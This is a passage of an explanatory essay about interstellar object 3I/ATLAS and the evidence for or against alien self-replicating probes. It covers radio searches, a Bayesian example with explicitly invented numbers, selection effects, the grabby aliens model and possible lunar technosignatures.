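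Hibberd and colleagues made a testable prediction. If 3I/ATLAS was going to intercept Earth or send something here, the best arrival dates were between 21 November and 5 December 2025, and nothing arrived. They also said that a significant acceleration not caused by gravity would be a huge find. *Nucleus and Postperihelion Activity of Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2026) reports such an acceleration, but escaping gas pushes ordinary comets in the same way, so the measurement did not help distinguish a comet from a spacecraft.

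In July, Hibberd and colleagues listed the lack of any detected gas as a point in favour of 3I/ATLAS being technological. Observers later found plenty of water. *Perihelion Asymmetry in the Water Production Rate of the Interstellar Object 3I/ATLAS* (2026) shows that the water output rose steeply as the object approached the Sun and fell more gently afterwards. At the inbound rate, halving the distance to the Sun would have multiplied the output about 60 times. One would expect this pattern from ice warming in sunlight.

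Astronomers still disagree about the comet's size. Hubble images suggest a solid core with a radius of about 1.3 km, if its surface reflects 4% of sunlight. *Post-perihelion Photometric and Spectroscopic Monitoring of the Interstellar Comet 3I/ATLAS* (2026) compares the escaping gas with the push it gives the comet, and gets a radius between 0.45 and 0.65 km. *Inferring the mass and size of 3I/ATLAS from its non-gravitational acceleration* (2026) explains that the size is hard to determine partly because some of the water comes from icy grains that have already left the core and no longer push on it. But one estimate based on the water puts the comet's mass at 366 million tonnes, while the hollow light-sail that Hibberd and colleagues imagined would weigh at most 1,160 tonnes.

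Radio searches found nothing either. *Breakthrough Listen Observations of 3I/ATLAS with the Green Bank Telescope* (Jacobson-Bell, Croft and colleagues, 2025) describes a search on 18 December 2025, the day before the comet came closest to Earth. The team's software recorded 471,198 signals. All but nine also appeared when the telescope pointed elsewhere, and those nine were human interference. The search would have detected a transmitter broadcasting steadily in all directions with a tenth of a watt, about a tenth of a phone's power. However, the team observed the comet for only 15 minutes in each of four frequency bands, so they could have missed a transmitter that was switched off or aimed elsewhere.

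Hibberd and colleagues mention a Stanisław Lem novel in which a human ship is disguised as a comet, with a false crust and jets of gas. From a distance, a perfect disguise would look exactly like a real comet. Distant observations therefore can't rule out such a disguise, but nothing astronomers have seen makes it any likelier than it was before.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule can show how much an apparently empty sky should change someone's mind. Suppose a person starts out 60% sure that no alien probes are within reach of the Solar System, and gives a 20% chance each to restrained probes and resource-hungry ones. Suppose also that the chance of having seen nothing so far is 100% if there are no probes, 70% if there are restrained ones, and 1% if there are resource-hungry ones. All these numbers are invented. Multiplying each starting chance by the matching chance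 of seeing nothing, then scaling the results to add up to 100%, gives the updated chances.

| | No probes | Restrained | Hungry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting chance | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of seeing nothing | 1 | 0.7 | 0.01 |
| **Updated chance** | **80.9%** | **18.9%** | **0.3%** |
| Chance of seeing nothing, if hungry probes arrive almost unannounced | 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **Updated chance** | **71.4%** | **16.7%** | **11.9%** |

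In the first case, restrained probes end up 70 times as likely as hungry ones. That ratio depends almost entirely on the 0.01 chance of our seeing nothing if hungry probes exist. If they travel at close to the speed of light, we might well see nothing before they arrive, and raising the 0.01 to 0.5 cuts the ratio to 1.4.

If an expansion begins at a distance $D$ and moves at speed $v$, the warning time is

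$$D\left(\frac{1}{v} - \frac{1}{c}\right) - T,$$

where $c$ is the speed of light and $T$ is the delay between the first launch and any visible change at the star it came from. An expansion that began 1,000 light-years away would give 99,000 years of warning at 1% of light speed, less the delay, but only 10 years at 99%. If the builders took 22 years to enclose their star, the time that an industry doubling every six months would need, the fast probes would arrive before anyone on Earth saw the finished swarm. Olson makes the same point for expansion between galaxies, where the faster the front moves, the smaller the region from which anyone can watch it coming.

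The example also suggests that a better search might not be reassuring, even if it found nothing. Suppose a search of the Solar System was thorough enough to cut the chance of restrained probes staying unseen from 0.7 to 0.1, and it found nothing. The probability of restrained probes would drop to about 3%. If hungry probes arrive with almost no warning, they would then be five times as likely as restrained ones, because the search would have found no trace of them whether or not they were on their way.

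### Why Earth's survival says little

There is a problem with using 0.5 for fast expanders. Imagine that an expansion started at some time in the past, and that it could have started anywhere close enough for its light to have reached us by now. The chance that the expanders themselves have not yet arrived is

$$1 - \left(\frac{v}{c}\right)^3.$$

If light from probes spreading at 1% of light speed has reached us, the probes themselves almost certainly have not. For probes spreading at 99% of light speed, the chance that they have not yet arrived is only 3%. Seeing no sign of such fast probes should therefore be strong evidence that they don't exist.

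Earth's survival isn't evidence that the Galaxy is safe, because observers on Earth would find that it had survived however dangerous the Galaxy was. This is a selection effect. If probes had dismantled Earth for raw materials a hundred million years ago, nobody would be here to record it.

The 0.01 in the example could be the product of two probabilities. Suppose hungry probes would have left Earth alone only 2% of the time, and in half of those cases we wouldn't have seen them elsewhere. Then $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$. If our survival can't count as evidence, we remove the 0.02 and are left with 0.5. The selection effect can therefore weaken the evidence as much as speed does in the example.

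Some philosophers would object that Earth's survival is some evidence against resource-consuming probes. If 50 marksmen all fire at a prisoner and miss, he is right to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he couldn't have wondered about it if he had died. Similarly, a Galaxy without such probes is more likely to produce observers. How to reason in such cases is still disputed, so it seems safest not to treat Earth's survival as evidence either way.

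Evidence from other galaxies avoids the problem, because a civilization that filled a galaxy 300 million light-years away wouldn't have stopped humans from evolving. We could have seen such a civilization, but we haven't. If the Milky Way is typical, the limit from Huang and colleagues implies that the chance that it is full of resource-hungry machines is below one in 6,000, which makes the 20% in the example look much too high. The limit doesn't cover an expansion that has just begun, or one that crosses between galaxies at nearly the speed of light.

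The intact asteroid belt suggests that no lineage of probes settled in the solar system long ago and kept growing. Such machines could have stripped the belt and left Earth habitable, in which case we would be here to notice that it was missing.

### Loud and quiet expansion

In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues built the grabby aliens model around the selection effect. They assume life has to pass through several very unlikely steps to reach our level. If there are $n$ such steps, the chance that life on a planet has completed them by time $t$ grows roughly as $t^n$. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as another is a million times as likely to produce a civilization. Small stars can shine for trillions of years, so most civilizations should appear long after ours, which makes humanity look strangely early.

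Hanson and colleagues explain this by proposing that "grabby" civilizations expand fast, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent new civilizations from arising there. A civilization like ours must therefore appear early, in a place they haven't reached. The researchers estimate that grabby civilizations already control 40 to 50% of the universe and that we could meet them in 200 million to 2 billion years. In this model, these civilizations exist but are so far away that humanity would not compete with them for a very long time.

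The model's estimate of how fast grabby civilizations expand is based partly on the fact that we don't see any, so that fact can't also count as evidence that the model is right. The model is also meant to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early, but humanity may not be early at all if planets around small stars don't stay suitable for life for a very long time.

Ivliev questions the assumption that an expansion would be visible. If successful civilizations send only the small, mostly dormant machines he expects, the waste-heat surveys have been looking for something unlikely to exist. In that case, searchers should look instead for small, inactive objects on the Moon, on asteroids and in stable orbits, and for brief radio signals that don't repeat.

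An expansion this quiet is hard to test because galaxies would look equally dark without it. Ivliev himself doesn't believe quiet probes are all around us. He thinks the simplest explanation is that no civilization old and capable enough to send them arose within reach, because otherwise every such civilization would have had to stay hidden or hold back.

By his own figures, an empty Solar System is weaker evidence than he suggests. If his million to a billion probes were scattered at random among the Galaxy's 100 billion stars, the chance of finding one at the Sun would be between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. An empty Solar System would count against him only if the probes deliberately visited planets with life. He does expect them to choose their targets partly for scientific value, so looking for probes here is a reasonable test, but nobody has searched thoroughly enough.

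### Findings that would tell them apart

A single dormant probe would prove that somebody had sent it, but it might reveal little about how the senders treat their neighbours. Evidence of which resources machines had taken and which they had left would be more informative.

| Finding | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| A mined asteroid | Machines used local metal, in an amount we could estimate | Collisions and natural melting |
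| Odd isotope ratios in lunar rock | An old nuclear reactor | Unusual ore chemistry |
| A buried artifact meant for us | Makers who cared about later inhabitants | A lure |
| A dismantled planetary system | Hungry machines | Dust, or a galaxy behind the star |

A probe's mine might be difficult to recognize. Freitas's REPRO would need only one small asteroid, and the asteroid belt has a vast number of them. Ellery concludes in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* that asteroid mining would be hard to distinguish from natural processes.

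He is more hopeful about finding traces of reactors on the Moon. A thorium reactor turns thorium into uranium and splits it, leaving neodymium-144 and barium-137 among the products, so its waste would have unusually little thorium compared with those isotopes. All three last for billions of years, so the trace could outlast the machine. On Earth, geologists identified a natural uranium reactor at Oklo in Gabon from its unusual isotopes about 2 billion years after it had stopped. The amount of missing thorium could also indicate roughly how much energy the visitors had used, which would help to show whether their demand for resources was modest or large.

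The buried gift that Ellery imagines would be the clearest sign of goodwill, but cameras in orbit couldn't see it. Smaller traces may be easier to find. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that searching even a cubic metre of lunar soil could begin to limit estimates of how many technological civilizations the Galaxy has had.

A dismantled planetary system around another star would show that machines that consume resources on this scale exist, and how close they are. The most important evidence for humanity would be how they had treated any living planet there. If they had used up the asteroids and enclosed the star but left a gap for light to reach the planet, we would know that at least one lineage of machines had been willing to give up some of the star's energy for its neighbours, whereas a planet left frozen in the dark would show that this lineage had been unwilling to do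 so.
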